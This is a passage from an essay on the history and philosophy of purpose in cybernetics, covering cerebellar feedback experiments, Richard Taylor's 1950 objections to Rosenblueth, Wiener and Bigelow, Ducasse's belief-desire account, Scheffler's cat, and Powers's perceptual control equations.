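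Zero delay is impossible if people wait to see the cursor. Zimmet and colleagues conclude that healthy people predict where their hand is from the commands they have sent to it, as a Smith predictor does, and that patients have partly lost this ability. On their account, everyone has the delay, but a healthy cerebellum compensates for it. Another test also suggests that patients predict poorly. When the target followed a single regular rhythm, healthy people tracked it with almost no lag, while patients fell further behind as the rhythm became faster.

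Wiener was probably right about the kind of failure but wrong about its cause, at least for this task. With eleven people in each group, a small difference in strength could go undetected, and the zero comes from a deliberately simple model. The experimenters also tried to help patients by altering the cursor according to how fast the arm was accelerating. This reduced the initial overshoot or undershoot when patients reached for a target, but it did not eliminate the oscillation that the 1943 conjecture was about.

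Disturbing a healthy cerebellum gives more direct evidence. In *Disruption of State Estimation in the Human Lateral Cerebellum* (2007), Miall, Christensen and colleagues asked volunteers to move an arm slowly to the right without seeing it, and then, at a sound, to reach quickly for a target they had seen earlier. To aim correctly, the brain needs to know where the moving hand is at that moment. On half the trials, the experimenters applied three magnetic pulses over the cerebellum just after the sound. In 32 people, the pulses shifted the initial direction of the reach by about 5 degrees on average, as if the hand were still where it had been 138 milliseconds earlier.

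Magnetic pulses are loud and uncomfortable, so the experimenters also stimulated the neck and two other parts of the brain, and startled people with noise. These controls produced smaller errors. When 13 people moved to the left before reaching, the error in direction reversed, as expected if the brain was using an old position. When nine people kept the arm still, so that old information was still correct, the error was no larger than in the controls. The 138 milliseconds is also close to the lower end of the feedback delay that Zimmet and colleagues later estimated for patients, using a quite different method.

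### The cerebellum as a predictor

Most specialists now accept some version of this account. They think the cerebellum holds a forward model, which takes a copy of a command to the muscles and predicts what the senses will report. *Purkinje Cells in Crus I and II Encode the Visual Stimulus*, a paper from August 2026, describes the evidence for such a model as strong and says the model allows fast, precisely timed action without waiting for the senses. Recordings in *Stage-dependent cerebrocerebellar communication during sensorimotor processing* (2025) offer mild support. Activity in the cerebral cortex slightly precedes activity in the cerebellum while a movement is being prepared, and the order largely reverses once the movement starts, but many other theories would allow the same pattern.

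In *Disentangling acute motor deficits and adaptive responses* (2025), experimenters temporarily blocked the cerebellum's output to the motor cortex in monkeys. The monkeys' reaches became slower, partly because their muscles produced less force. The monkeys also failed to compensate for the forces that movement at one joint exerts on another, and their movements became more variable. Poor prediction could explain the failure to compensate, but it doesn't obviously explain the weakness.

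Wiener's idea of excessive feedback has not disappeared entirely. *Modeling framework disentangles cerebellar mechanisms in speech feedback control* (2026) examines how speakers correct themselves when experimenters alter what they hear of their own speech. Speakers with cerebellar degeneration correct too much. In the study's model, the cause is uncertain prediction: a brain that cannot rely on its own forecast gives more weight to the senses and so reacts more strongly to any discrepancy. But Zimmet and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which patients responded more weakly than healthy people to a sudden push on the elbow. The strength of correction therefore seems to vary with the task, and poor prediction may change it.

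A minority rejects the whole approach. Mangalam (2025), in *The illusion of internal models in biological movement*, argues that researchers have borrowed the internal model from control engineering, Wiener's included, and only ever infer it from behavior. With enough adjustable parts, he says, such a model can fit almost any movement after the fact. The criticism has some force against the fitted delay of zero, which Zimmet and colleagues chose from many possible models because it matched the data. It applies less to the magnetic stimulation experiment, which tested whether the error would reverse with the direction of movement and nearly vanish when the arm was still. Either prediction could have failed. The experiment makes it likely that the cerebellum helps keep information about the hand up to date, but how its cells do so is much less certain.

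The 1943 conjecture has therefore held up better than most guesses based on a single resemblance. The cerebellum does seem important in making feedback work, but it appears to do this largely by predicting. The 1943 classification treats prediction as a refinement that only some feedback systems have. Under the modern account, even lifting a glass to one's mouth requires it, because sensory feedback always lags behind a hand moving at normal speed.

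### Reaching without feeling the hand

Rosenblueth and colleagues also claimed, more broadly, that reaching a goal requires some signal from it and that all purposeful behavior requires negative feedback. Both claims can be tested in people who have lost the feeling in their limbs.

The best-studied of these patients is known as IW. At 19, after a viral infection, he lost the senses of touch, movement and position from the neck down, although the nerves to his muscles were unharmed. According to *Motor output variability, deafferentation, and putative deficits in kinesthetic reafference*, he could not at first move in any controlled way. He taught himself to move again by watching his limbs and deliberately planning every action, and he goes to bed when a head cold clouds his thinking. His history supports Wiener's view of tabes dorsalis, since sight replaced the missing sense in the feedback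 loop.

Miall, Haggard and Cole (2017), in *Control of wrist movement in deafferented man*, hid IW's hand, moved his wrist to a random angle that he could neither see nor feel, and asked him to turn it to a point marked by a light. He missed by about 5.1 degrees on average, compared with 4.8 degrees for healthy people in a similar task at another laboratory.

On many trials, his wrist went first to a central position and then to the target, which suggests how he did it. Miall and colleagues propose that he could bring his wrist to the center from any starting angle by tensing the opposing muscles together, then make a movement of the right size from that known position. When they told him to make a single movement straight to the target, his average error rose to 8.6 degrees and his results became almost three times as variable.

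IW's case is consistent with the weaker claim, because he could see the light and so had a signal from the goal at some time. It contradicts the stronger claim, because negative feedback requires the system to sense its error, and IW had no information about the angle of his wrist before, during or after the movement. He is a better counterexample than the striking frog, which can presumably sense its own posture before it strikes. He reached the goal with a movement whose end did not depend on where it began. But he is one man with some 25 years of practice, and the experiments do not show that other people control their movements in this way.

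Miall and colleagues recount that Polit and Bizzi found that monkeys without sensation in a limb still reached the right position when something pushed the arm off course during the movement. One explanation is that muscles are springy, so for any given tension in two opposing muscles, a joint has one angle at which they balance, and the arm settles there by itself. A later study of two people without limb sensation found instead that they moved by a set amount, not to a set position.

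Powers dismissed the monkey experiments as an attack on a claim nobody had made, that there can be no behavior without feedback. He was right about behavior in general, but the 1943 paper made a similar claim about purposeful behavior. His other points are stronger. The animals could have learned to rely on sight and other senses while they recovered. Springy muscles also resist a push only up to a point, so a load that bends the limb further leaves it bent. *The contributions of vision and haptics to reaching and grasping* describes a patient, GO, whose small errors added up quickly when nothing corrected them. He could trace shapes and tap his fingers accurately while watching his hand, but could no longer do so after about 30 seconds without sight or touch to guide him.

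## What did Richard Taylor object to, and was he answered?

Richard Taylor, a philosopher at Brown University, had two main objections to the 1943 paper. He argued that its definitions cover far more than Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow wanted, and that nobody can say what a machine's goal is without implicitly relying on human purposes. Rosenblueth and Wiener replied, and Taylor wrote a rejoinder. All three papers appeared in October 1950 in *Philosophy of Science*, which had published the original and listed Wiener on its advisory board in 1950.

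Taylor explained that he was examining the essay seven years later because cybernetics had given it an importance that few could have seen in 1943, and Wiener's 1948 book was attracting readers well outside the sciences. He called the essay highly original and provocative, then attacked it almost line by line. *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener's 1950 reply, lists his objections to their criteria for purposeful behavior, their definition of behavior, their idea of the vague as opposed to the general, their use of the word "correlation", and their statement that a system may reach a final condition. It adds that he seemed to object emphatically to almost everything in the 1943 paper.

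### Definitions that let in too much

Taylor correctly remarked that, on the 1943 definition, a perfectly still object "behaves" whenever things move around it. A milestone beside a busy road, for example, is behaving because its distance from every passing car changes. This does little to weaken the 1943 paper, because in its scheme only active behavior can be purposeful, and the milestone supplies no energy.

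The reply weakened this defense by allowing that passive behavior, such as the turning of a compass needle, can be purposeful. The only reason left to deny that the milestone is purposeful was then that nobody would interpret its behavior as directed to a goal, and Taylor thought people could interpret almost anything that way.

A general term can cover many things and still have a sharp boundary, while a vague term leaves it unclear what it covers. "Any change with respect to the surroundings" is general, and further conditions can make it as narrow as needed. "May be interpreted as directed to a goal" is vague, and further conditions do not remove the vagueness. The distinction therefore helps Rosenblueth and Wiener with the milestone but not with the question of what counts as a goal.

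Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow defined reaching a goal as reaching a "definite correlation" with something else. Taylor noted that they never define "correlation" and use the word only once. In its loose sense, two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relationship. In its stricter sense, one kind of thing constantly accompanies another, as mental states accompany brain processes or as the two hands of a clock move together. Taylor thought they meant the loose sense and that the strict one would not change their argument.

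Both readings of "correlation" cause trouble. In the loose sense, any two objects are always correlated somehow, so only the word "definite" limits what can be a goal. The strict sense would exclude a torpedo that usually misses. The problem is more in the wording than in the idea, since "contact with the ship" is clear enough without the word "correlation".

The phrase "final condition" is a more serious problem, because every process that stops ends in some final condition. A wall clock that runs down at eleven, for example, stops with its hands in a definite position. In his rejoinder Taylor cited the philosopher C. A. Mace, who had argued in 1935 that one can plausibly pick any actual result as the end of a supposedly teleological process.

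In 1969 the Hungarian philosopher Edit Rózsahegyi examined the exchange in *A kibernetikai „belső cél" fogalom filozófiai tartalmáról*, using the stopped clock to explain what Rosenblueth and Wiener had in mind. The hour at which the clock stops does not help explain how it ran before, whereas nobody can explain the course of a homing torpedo without mentioning its target. This is a good answer to Mace's point. It requires a goal to help explain the behavior that leads to it, which is a stronger condition than being final, and the 1943 definition does not include this condition.

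### The torpedo on a rope

Taylor's most effective example was a torpedo with no homing device, which a ship pulls in by a rope attached to its nose. Like a homing torpedo, it ends up hitting the ship, and if a wave pushes it aside, the rope pulls it back. If the rope is 100 meters long and pulls with a force of 1,000 newtons, the sideways part of the pull is 100 newtons when the torpedo is 10 meters off its line and 200 newtons when it is 20 meters off. The correction grows with the error, as in the simplest kind of steering by feedback.

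Whether the rope provides negative feedback depends on the definition. Rosenblueth and colleagues require the error to control the behavior through signals from the goal. Taylor's looser definition requires only that the effects of an object's behavior act back on it indirectly and oppose whatever it is doing. The rope easily meets Taylor's definition, because the torpedo's drift changes the angle of the rope, and the changed pull opposes the drift. It is less clear that the rope meets the original definition, since a pull is not obviously a signal.

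In 1943 Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow could have dismissed the example because the ship supplies all the energy, which makes the towed torpedo passive and therefore not purposeful. The reply gave up this defense too, by calling a compass needle purposeful. The earth's magnetic field turns the needle much as the rope turns the torpedo, so there is little reason to call one purposeful and not the other. Rosenblueth and Wiener could accept this and still deny that the towed torpedo is teleological, but "purposeful" would then mean very little.

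A better defense starts by distinguishing responding to a thing from being dragged by it. The sound of a ship carries far too little energy to turn a torpedo. The torpedo's own motor turns the rudder, and the wiring between the microphones and the motor determines which way. If someone reverses the wiring, the same sound makes the torpedo turn away, whereas a rope could only pull it toward the ship. According to Rózsahegyi, the reply makes a similar point about light-sensitive machines, whose goal may be to seek light or to avoid it.

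This defense seems essentially right to me, but it relies on how the torpedo works inside. An experimenter could partly avoid that by testing from outside. Blocking the sound leaves the homing torpedo running at full speed without a direction, while cutting the rope leaves the other torpedo with no propulsion at all. But these tests separate signals from forces, a distinction missing from the 1943 definition of purpose.

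The philosopher William Wimsatt thought the whole dispute had passed over this issue. In *Some Problems with the Concept of ‘Feedback’* (1970), he observed that Taylor and others had mainly attacked the 1943 paper's black-box assumptions and its choice of the word "teleological", and that both sides accepted the concept of feedback itself on more or less intuitive grounds. The rope supports his complaint, since it is a counterexample only on some accounts of what feedback is.

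### Whose goal is it?

Taylor also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate thing without tacitly introducing human purposes. A successful homing torpedo reaches a ship, explodes and leaves fragments on the seabed. People call reaching the ship the goal and the fragments a side effect, perhaps only because they know what torpedoes are for. Taylor noted that Y. H. Krikorian had discussed the same difficulty in 1949.

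Rosenblueth and Wiener replied that the designer's purposes are irrelevant. As Rózsahegyi reports, they held that a self-steering machine has a goal of its own. A sound-homing torpedo's goal is the source of the sound, a light-seeking machine's is the light, and a mechanical dog's is the rabbit it chases.

An experiment could support them. If someone lowers a loudspeaker into the water and plays engine noise through it, the torpedo will head for the loudspeaker. Its behavior is therefore directed at a source of sound, although the navy that launched it wanted to sink a ship. The fragments on the seabed are also ruled out as its goal, because moving the seabed up or down would not change the steering. The experimenter does not need to know anything about the builders. The reply can therefore meet Taylor's objection for machines that sense their targets, but the goal it identifies is often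 not the one that people had in mind. On this view it was a mistake to say that the torpedo's goal was contact with a ship.

Rózsahegyi is not satisfied. She considers a ship with an automatic steering device that receives signals from a set course. In special circumstances, the same device could respond to the same signals by holding the ship at an angle to that course. The course alone therefore does not determine the goal, which is a relation between the ship and the course. That relation depends on the device's internal structure, which people designed to bring it about. Until the ship reaches its final state, that state exists only in someone's mind. She concludes that one cannot explain what the device's goal is without mentioning human purposes.

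She does not conclude from this that all machines are alike. A hunting rifle works the same way whether its bullet hits an animal or flies into the air, so one can describe its operation without mentioning the animal. But a homing torpedo's whole operation changes when a target appears. She allows that in this limited sense a torpedo has an inner purposiveness, provided one remembers that this purposiveness is an abstraction from the human activity to which the torpedo belongs.

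The argument about the ship shows that the target object does not determine the goal, but not that we have to ask the designers what the goal is. An observer could push the ship off its heading several times and record the angle to which it returns. The ship has that goal because of human work, but the experiment is enough to find out what the goal is. Taylor remained unconvinced, and wrote in his rejoinder that Rosenblueth and Wiener's description of a goal would still force them to fall back on human purposes. He was right about their description, because "a final condition" gives no way to choose among the final conditions, but he did not show that a better description was impossible.

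### The car and the case for one method

In their reply, as Rózsahegyi quotes it, Rosenblueth and Wiener held that one must recognize purpose from the nature of the act, not by studying or speculating about the structure and nature of the acting object. The example of the car that follows a man down a road applies this rule. If the car behaves the same way with a driver as with mechanical sense organs and controls, whatever shows its purpose in one case also shows it in the other.

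Rosenblueth and Wiener concluded that people and animals are like machines from a scientific standpoint, because the only fruitful methods for studying them also apply to machines. This is a claim about method, and Pickering goes too far in writing that the 1943 paper "erased the difference between machines, animals, and, indeed, humans". Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow listed many differences in structure and allowed for some in behavior. In their reply, Rosenblueth and Wiener assert that these differences do not call for a separate science of purpose.

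The argument works for the path of the car. Someone who wants to predict where it will be in two seconds needs to know its speed, the man's position and how the car responds when he dodges. The answer is the same whether a person or a machine is steering. The argument works less well over a longer period. A human driver may lose his nerve, notice a policeman or change his mind when the man shouts. An automatic car will do these things only if its builders have given it the means. Rosenblueth and Wiener could reply that these are further differences in behavior, which their method would detect. But then the example shows only that the driver makes no difference to the part of the behavior that they chose to describe.

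Rosenblueth and Wiener complained in turn that Taylor had never said what he thought purpose was, and argued that this weakened his criticism. Taylor admitted that the omission made his paper less interesting but denied that it weakened the criticism. He was right about the logic, because a critic can show that a definition is too broad by giving one case that everyone agrees it should exclude, without offering a rival definition.

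Taylor's objection depends on "purposeful" keeping its ordinary meaning. If it is a technical term that Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow may define as they like, the towed torpedo is simply an unexpected case of purposeful behavior. But Rosenblueth and Wiener could not rely on this defense, because they wanted to restore to science something that people had always meant by purpose. A technical definition alone would not do that, just as defining "work" as force times distance does not explain why office work is tiring.

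### The same car with three drivers

Taylor's rejoinder thanked his opponents for a "penetrating and admirably lucid discussion" that had removed some of the difficulties. He then used their own example against them. In Rózsahegyi's account of the argument, a car follows a pedestrian, gets closer and perhaps hits him. The driver may have meant to run him down or only to frighten him, or the brakes may have failed, in which case the approach served no purpose. We cannot tell from the movements alone which of these is true, so purpose cannot consist in the movements.

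*The Engineering of Purpose* quotes the original passage, in which the car follows the man "with the clear purpose of running him down". Rosenblueth and Wiener therefore included the purpose in their description of the case before asking whether a driver makes any difference to the analysis. Taylor's three drivers show how much Rosenblueth and Wiener assumed in calling the purpose "clear".

The strength of the argument depends on how much behavior the observer is allowed to see. A driver whose brakes have failed will not steer after a man who jumps aside, so a single dodge could rule out that possibility. It is harder to tell a driver who wants to kill the man from one who wants to frighten him, because they behave alike until the last moment. But if the same driver came after the man on twenty occasions, an observer would find out whether he always swerved. Taylor's example refutes anyone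 who infers a purpose from one stretch of movement, but not someone who counts everything the car would do under other conditions as part of its behavior.

This broader notion of behavior is close to what Rosenblueth and Wiener needed, since steering by feedback is a pattern of responses to many possible disturbances. But it is harder to observe. We can't run twenty trials with the man in the road, and a driver may pursue a purpose only once. In such cases we usually ask the driver what he intended, or look for evidence of a quarrel between the two men.

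Taylor also argued, in a footnote, that people may have to infer the purposes of others from their behavior, but a person does not have to watch his own behavior to discover his purpose. The driver knows whether he means to kill before the car has moved. This is awkward for a rule that we should recognize purpose from the act, and especially for Rosenblueth and Wiener, because the 1943 paper had itself relied on what a person selects when deciding to drink a glass of water.

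However, the footnote concerns how people know their purposes, which does not settle what purpose is. A person might have a special way of knowing about something that others can detect from outside. I can tell that my knee is bent without looking, but the bend is still a fact about my leg that anyone else can see. People are also sometimes wrong about why they did something, and their friends, who have only their behavior to go on, are sometimes right.

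### Desire and belief

In the rejoinder Taylor finally gave his own account. He held that purposeful behavior requires more than a certain pattern of movement, since the agent must already have a desire and a belief about some future state of affairs. This distinguishes the three drivers. One wants to hit the man, another wants to scare him and believes that driving close will do it, and the third has no desire that accounts for the car's approach. The account also allows for people who pursue things that do not exist.

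Taylor took the idea from C. J. Ducasse's *Explanation, Mechanism, and Teleology* (1926), a reply to the psychologist E. R. Guthrie. Guthrie had defended the use of purpose in explanation. Ducasse agreed but thought Guthrie counted far too many things as purposive.

Ducasse held that we explain a fact by supposing something that would have been sufficient to produce it under a known law. If shaking a tree makes ripe apples fall, then supposing that someone shook the tree explains why an apple fell. Explanations by purpose often start from a law of another form, such as that a plant will live only if there is moisture. Saying that there is moisture because the plant is going to live explains nothing, since the plant's survival depends on the moisture and comes after it.

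Ducasse says that the Devil then whispers a solution: an intelligence knew the plant needed moisture, wanted it to live, and so supplied the moisture. This would be a real explanation, but it uses a different law, that an agent who desires one thing and believes it depends on another is likely to bring about the other. The plant's need for moisture now enters the explanation only as something the agent believes. We would also have to weigh this explanation against others, such as an evolutionary one, on the usual grounds of probability and simplicity.

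He illustrates the temptation with a hospital ward in which every soldier has a wound that missed the vital organs. A pious visitor sees God's mercy at work, but the soldiers with other wounds have died. Ducasse treats the balance of salts in an animal's blood in the same way. Since animals that fail to keep the balance sicken or die, we can infer that a healthy animal has somehow kept it, but not that anything intended the animal to be healthy.

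His definition of a purposive act has three conditions:

1. The performer believes in some law, for example that if X occurs, Y will occur.
2. The performer desires that Y occur.
3. The belief and the desire together cause the performer to do X.

Under the third condition, the desire and the belief come before the act, as causes normally do. Ducasse therefore agrees with Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow that purpose needs no future cause, but he disagrees about which present causes matter.

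Ducasse had already considered a feedback device, a water tank with a floating ball. When someone draws water off, the ball sinks and opens the intake pipe, and the tank refills until the ball has risen again. He grants that the process is automatic but calls it purely mechanical, because "automatism is one thing and purposiveness another". In his view, calling the restored level an "end" and not merely an "effect" expresses our own interest in having a full tank. Taylor makes the same criticism of a torpedo when he charges that people tacitly bring in human purposes.

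Taylor strengthened the point with another old paper, by Stevenson Smith. In 1914 Smith had collected many examples of what Rosenblueth and Wiener later called teleological behavior, but he described them as automatic adjustment and never connected them with purpose. One can therefore describe such cases without the vocabulary of purpose. That does not make the vocabulary wrong, but Rosenblueth and Wiener must say what their description adds.

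### Does the analysis cover animals and machines?

Ducasse tests his definition on two of Smith's examples of regulation, a squirrel and a prospector. He says nobody thinks that the squirrel storing nuts believes they will save it from starving next winter, or that it now desires not to starve then, so its act is not purposive. The prospector believes he will probably find gold if he digs, and he desires to find some, so his act is purposive even though Smith's description also fits it.

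This excludes the squirrel too quickly. The squirrel may have no thoughts about winter and still want to get this nut into that hole. Its act would then be purposive with respect to the hole but not the winter. Ducasse's definition allows for this, since it judges an act relative to a particular desired result, but he does not discuss it. He also gives no test for whether an animal has a belief. He says that behaviorists and their opponents seldom disagree about when beliefs and desires are present, only about how to describe them. That may be true of prospectors, but it is much less true of frogs and bloodhounds, which are among the animals the 1943 paper was meant to cover.

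Taylor used "belief" broadly. He wrote that if a man's chair collapses under him, we may say he believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about the chair, and that the same goes for desire. This makes it easier to include animals, since a cat that jumps onto a weak shelf believed, in this sense, that the shelf would hold. But it also makes it harder to exclude machines. If someone can believe a thing without ever thinking of it, one may ask why a torpedo heading for a loudspeaker does not believe there is a ship ahead. Taylor needs some further difference between the man and the torpedo, and he cannot simply appeal to the man's conscious thoughts, because a tacit belief is by definition not conscious.

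Ducasse's position on machines is less restrictive than it first appears. He says that events in inanimate nature cannot be purposive unless someone reads belief and desire into them, but also that it makes no essential difference whether we describe belief and desire in terms of consciousness or in terms of "neurons and nerve currents". If they are particular neural mechanisms, an act is purposive exactly when those mechanisms are involved. He concludes that mechanism and teleology are logically compatible. On this view a ball float has no purposes because it lacks the right kind of mechanism, not because it is a mechanism. Whether a machine could contain the right kind remains open.

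The two sides are therefore closer than their tone suggests. Rosenblueth and Wiener, like Ducasse, thought that a purposive system could be a physical system governed by ordinary causes. They disagreed over whether its internal organization matters. The rule in the 1950 reply forbids an observer to consult it, while Ducasse's definition makes it decisive. I think Ducasse is right on this point. The towed and homing torpedoes differ in what happens between input and output, as do the drivers of the car, so the rule excludes the evidence that would settle such cases.

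Rózsahegyi thinks Taylor was obviously right about conscious human action, and that Rosenblueth and Wiener were wrong to offer their rule as a general one. But she objects that Taylor set human purpose against the cybernetic principle without asking what the principle might mean within its own field. She treats it as a special method for describing self-correcting machines, so a torpedo's lack of desire does not refute it. This is a fair defense of what engineers do with the idea, but not of the 1943 paper, which applied the idea to amoebas, cats and people.

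### *Action and Purpose*

In 1950 Taylor still explained purposeful behavior by causes, but he gave this up in his book *Action and Purpose* (1966). He now held that a person who acts brings the action about himself, and that one cannot reduce this to events inside him, such as desires, causing his body to move. To explain an action by its purpose is to say what the agent did it for, which Taylor no longer regarded as naming its cause.

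Taylor's 1966 book rules out the possibility, which Ducasse had left open, that a machine could have purposes. On the 1950 analysis, a machine with the right internal causes would have them, and the remaining question was what those causes are. In the book, Taylor holds that no arrangement of internal causes is sufficient, whether feedback loops or desires and beliefs. He also avoids the difficulty about tacit belief, since he no longer needs a definition of belief strict enough to exclude torpedoes.

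Without Ducasse's third condition, Taylor cannot use causation to tell which desire a person acted on. Suppose a driver wants both to frighten a pedestrian and to reach a shop at the end of the road. Driving toward the man serves both desires, but the driver may have done it only to reach the shop. For Ducasse, this means that the desire to reach the shop caused him to drive and the desire to frighten the man did not. Someone who denies that desires cause actions needs another way to distinguish this case from one in which he drove to frighten the man. Saying that the driver himself brought the action about doesn't help, because that is true in both cases.

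## How can behavior be steered by a goal that is absent or never reached?

Rosenblueth and colleagues wrote that if a purposeful animal or machine is to attain its goal, "some signals from the goal are necessary at some time". A cat chasing a mouse across the floor gets plenty of these signals. But cats also wait in front of empty mouseholes, and alchemists searched for the philosopher's stone. No signal can come from a mouse that isn't there or a stone that never existed, yet the cat and the alchemist seem to be clear examples of having a goal.

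### Scheffler's cat

Tugby (2024), in *Teleology*, traces this objection to Taylor's 1950 rejoinder. Taylor's own account, which rests on desire and belief, avoids it. Israel Scheffler, a philosopher of science at Harvard, raised further problems for accounts of purpose that leave out desires and beliefs in his article *Thoughts on Teleology* (1959) and his book *The Anatomy of Inquiry* (1963).

A defender of the 1943 paper could argue that some other signal, such as the smell of mice from the hole, keeps the cat there. But then the smell or the hole would be the goal, and the cat has already reached both. The defense works better for a homing torpedo, which steers toward whatever makes the right noise.

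Other goals exist but are never reached. A homing missile may follow a decoy until its fuel runs out, and Scheffler describes a dog in a cave that paws at a door nobody opens. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow can accept such cases, since they ask only that an observer may interpret the behavior as directed to a goal, and their own examples include the patient who spills his water. The dog is a bigger problem for the Cambridge philosopher R. B. Braithwaite, who proposed a stricter test in 1953. He held that goal-directed behavior reaches the same outcome by different causal routes under different conditions, and that we learn what those conditions are by watching similar behavior succeed, but the dog's pawing does not get it out of the cave by any route.

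According to *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024), Scheffler allowed that Braithwaite could drop the requirement of success. Behavior would then count as directed at an outcome if it would lead there under some conditions, even if those conditions never arise. Scheffler's example of a cat shows why this is too weak. The cat crouches in front of a mousehole and nothing comes out. If we imagine a mouse there, the crouching leads to the cat catching it, but if we imagine a bowl of cream instead, the same crouching leads to the cat drinking it. Nothing favors one imagined addition over the other, so on this account the cat is waiting for cream as much as for a mouse, and for everything else it would go after. Scheffler called this the "difficulty of multiple goals".

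The difficulty arises even when the cat succeeds. A cat that catches its mouse also arrives at a particular floorboard and ends up further from its bed, and each of these is a "definite correlation" with some other object, which is enough to count as a goal under the 1943 definition. Tugby stresses that the difficulty is more than our inability to tell which goal the animal has. On a theory that identifies having a goal with showing a pattern of behavior, there is no fact about which goal it has when the pattern fits several.

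Further trials can rule out cream as the cat's goal. If someone blocks the hole and opens another a meter away, the cat will probably move, but carrying a bowl of cream around the next room will not change where it crouches. These trials show that the crouching depends on the hole, but it is harder to show that the cat is after mice in particular and not any small animal that might come out. The trials also count as evidence only if what the cat would do in other circumstances tells us about its goal in this one.

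### What the cat would have done

One could go further and say that the goal consists only of such facts. The cat is after a mouse if it would chase and catch any mouse that appeared. Tugby thinks this is probably the best hope for a theory that defines goals without mentioning minds, but gives a counterexample. Just as the mouse appears, the cat's owner offers some salmon, and the cat turns to the salmon. The cat would not have caught the mouse, but it was certainly waiting for one. Adding "unless the cat's goal changes" saves the definition but makes it circular. Adding "in ordinary conditions" is little better, since we have to know the goal to decide which conditions count as ordinary.

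Tugby points out that philosophers met the same obstacle when they tried to define much simpler properties. In an example from C. B. Martin, an electric wire is defined as live if current would flow into any conductor that touched it. If a device cut the power at the instant of contact, no conductor would ever draw current from the wire, yet the wire would be live until something touched it. Tugby suggests treating goal-directedness as a real property in its own right, which explains what a system would do and does not reduce to it.

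An electrician doesn't have to go that far. The wire is live because it has a voltage, and the device doesn't change that until something touches the wire. If some physical state of the cat were related to its hunting as voltage is to current, that state could determine the cat's goal whether or not a mouse ever came out, and regardless of what the owner did with the salmon.

### A goal inside the system

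Control engineers already had such a state, the reference signal, a value inside a control system that the system compares with what it senses. Cziko, in *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose*, explains it using a car's cruise control. When the driver presses a button at 65 miles per hour, the system stores an electrical signal corresponding to that speed. If the speedometer later reads 70, a part called the comparator subtracts 70 from 65 and gets −5, and the system cuts the fuel until the difference is gone.

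The stored signal affects the throttle even when the car is not traveling at 65. On a hill so steep that the car slows to 50 with the throttle wide open, the signal still corresponds to 65, which explains why the throttle is open. The stored signal also makes the problem of multiple goals easier, because the system compares only the car's speed with a stored value, although the car has countless new relations to the things around it by the end of a journey.

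The psychologists George Miller and Eugene Galanter and the brain scientist Karl Pribram built a general theory of action on this kind of comparison in *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (1960). Psychologists commonly took the reflex, in which a stimulus sets off a response, as the basic unit of behavior. Miller, Galanter and Pribram proposed replacing it with a loop they called the TOTE, for test, operate, test, exit. In their example, a carpenter hammering a nail tests whether its head sticks up. If it does, he operates by hitting it, then tests again. When the head is flush with the wood, he exits and moves on. The hitting contains smaller loops, since he lifts the hammer if it is down and strikes if it is up.

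The carpenter is guided by the difference between the nail he sees and the standard in his test, since no flush nail exists yet to send him signals. The loop also describes a man who looks for his keys in one room after another. If he has left them in a taxi, the test never succeeds, and he keeps looking until some other test, such as a look at the clock, ends the search. An alchemist's search works the same way.

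### Powers and the wrong label

William Powers, who took the idea furthest, published a feedback theory of behavior with two colleagues in 1960 and set it out at length in *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973). Psychologists now call it perceptual control theory. In *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, Powers (1978) tried to explain why the revolution in psychology expected from cybernetics never happened. He blamed several mistakes, including one in labeling.

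In a diagram that Wiener published in 1948, an arrow marked "input" enters the control system and meets the feedback at the comparator. Psychologists took this input to be a stimulus reaching the senses. Powers objected that it is the reference signal. The sensed signal enters where the feedback branches off from the output, and the diagram leaves out disturbances. Engineers draw the reference as an input because a person sets it from outside by turning a dial. Living things have no such dial, and according to Powers, processes inside the organism set its reference signals, and "purpose" is another name for these signals.

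Wiener's label is correct for a gun turret that receives its direction from a computer, so Powers's complaint is about the people who copied the diagram into psychology. But it is also relevant to the 1943 paper, in which the goal is sometimes a final condition and sometimes an object that sends signals. According to Powers, the cat's goal is an internal value for what it senses, and the mouse affects what the cat senses but is never the goal itself.

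Powers found the same confusion in studies of pilots and gunners. A typical diagram in this research labels the difference between a pointer and a mark on a screen "error" and shows the person responding to it. But a pilot who wants to lose altitude may deliberately keep the artificial horizon above its mark, and then the supposed error is what the pilot intends. When a subject chooses a different goal, experimenters can only stop and persuade the subject to aim for the mark. They then analyze the data as if the mark determined the goal, so the results don't show that the subject could have chosen another.

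### The equations of the loop

Powers asked people to hold a bar of light, the cursor, steady on a screen by moving a handle, while a computer pushed the cursor up and down. In a simple version of his equations, with every quantity in the same units,

cursor = handle + disturbance

handle = r − G × (cursor − r).

Here r is the reference, the position at which the person wants the cursor, and G is the strength of the person's response to a departure from it. Solving the two equations together gives

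cursor = r + disturbance ÷ (1 + G)

handle = r − disturbance × G ÷ (1 + G).

Powers estimated that G was typically at least 30. When G is 30, a disturbance of 31 units moves the cursor by only 1 unit, because the handle moves 30 units the other way.

A strength of 30 is possible, despite the limit of 2 in the pursuer's arithmetic, because a hand takes time to move. Powers showed that if the person and the screen took turns, the loop would settle down only at a strength below 1. The loop is stable, however, if the handle covers only a small fraction of the required distance before the cursor's new position begins to influence it. For a strength of 30, that fraction must be less than 2/31. A carpenter does work in turns with the nail, which stays where it is between blows, so the TOTE suits hammering better than steering.

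When G is large, the handle equation reduces to roughly r minus the disturbance, so the exact value of G hardly matters. Powers drew two conclusions from this. One is that a control system controls what it senses, not what it does. A driver who holds 65 miles per hour can work out how long a trip will take but not how much fuel it will use, because fuel use varies with every hill and headwind. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* includes a similar observation by Gerd Sommerhoff, that a rat that has learned to run through a maze to a box of food will swim there if the maze is flooded.

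The other conclusion concerns experiments in which psychologists vary a stimulus and record the response. Powers imagined a bird whose eyes cannot move in its head, watching a bug. As the bug moves, the bird's head turns by almost exactly the same angle, because any bird that keeps the bug's image in one place on its retina must turn its head that far, however crudely its nerves and muscles work. An experimenter who recorded both angles could wrongly conclude that the bird's nervous system converts one into the other with great precision. Powers called this a "behavioral illusion", because the experimenter seems to have measured the bird but has measured its surroundings.

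The illusion is complete only when control is perfect. Real systems make small errors that carry information about the system, so Zimmet and colleagues could estimate their patients' delays from imperfect tracking.

### Six experiments with a cursor

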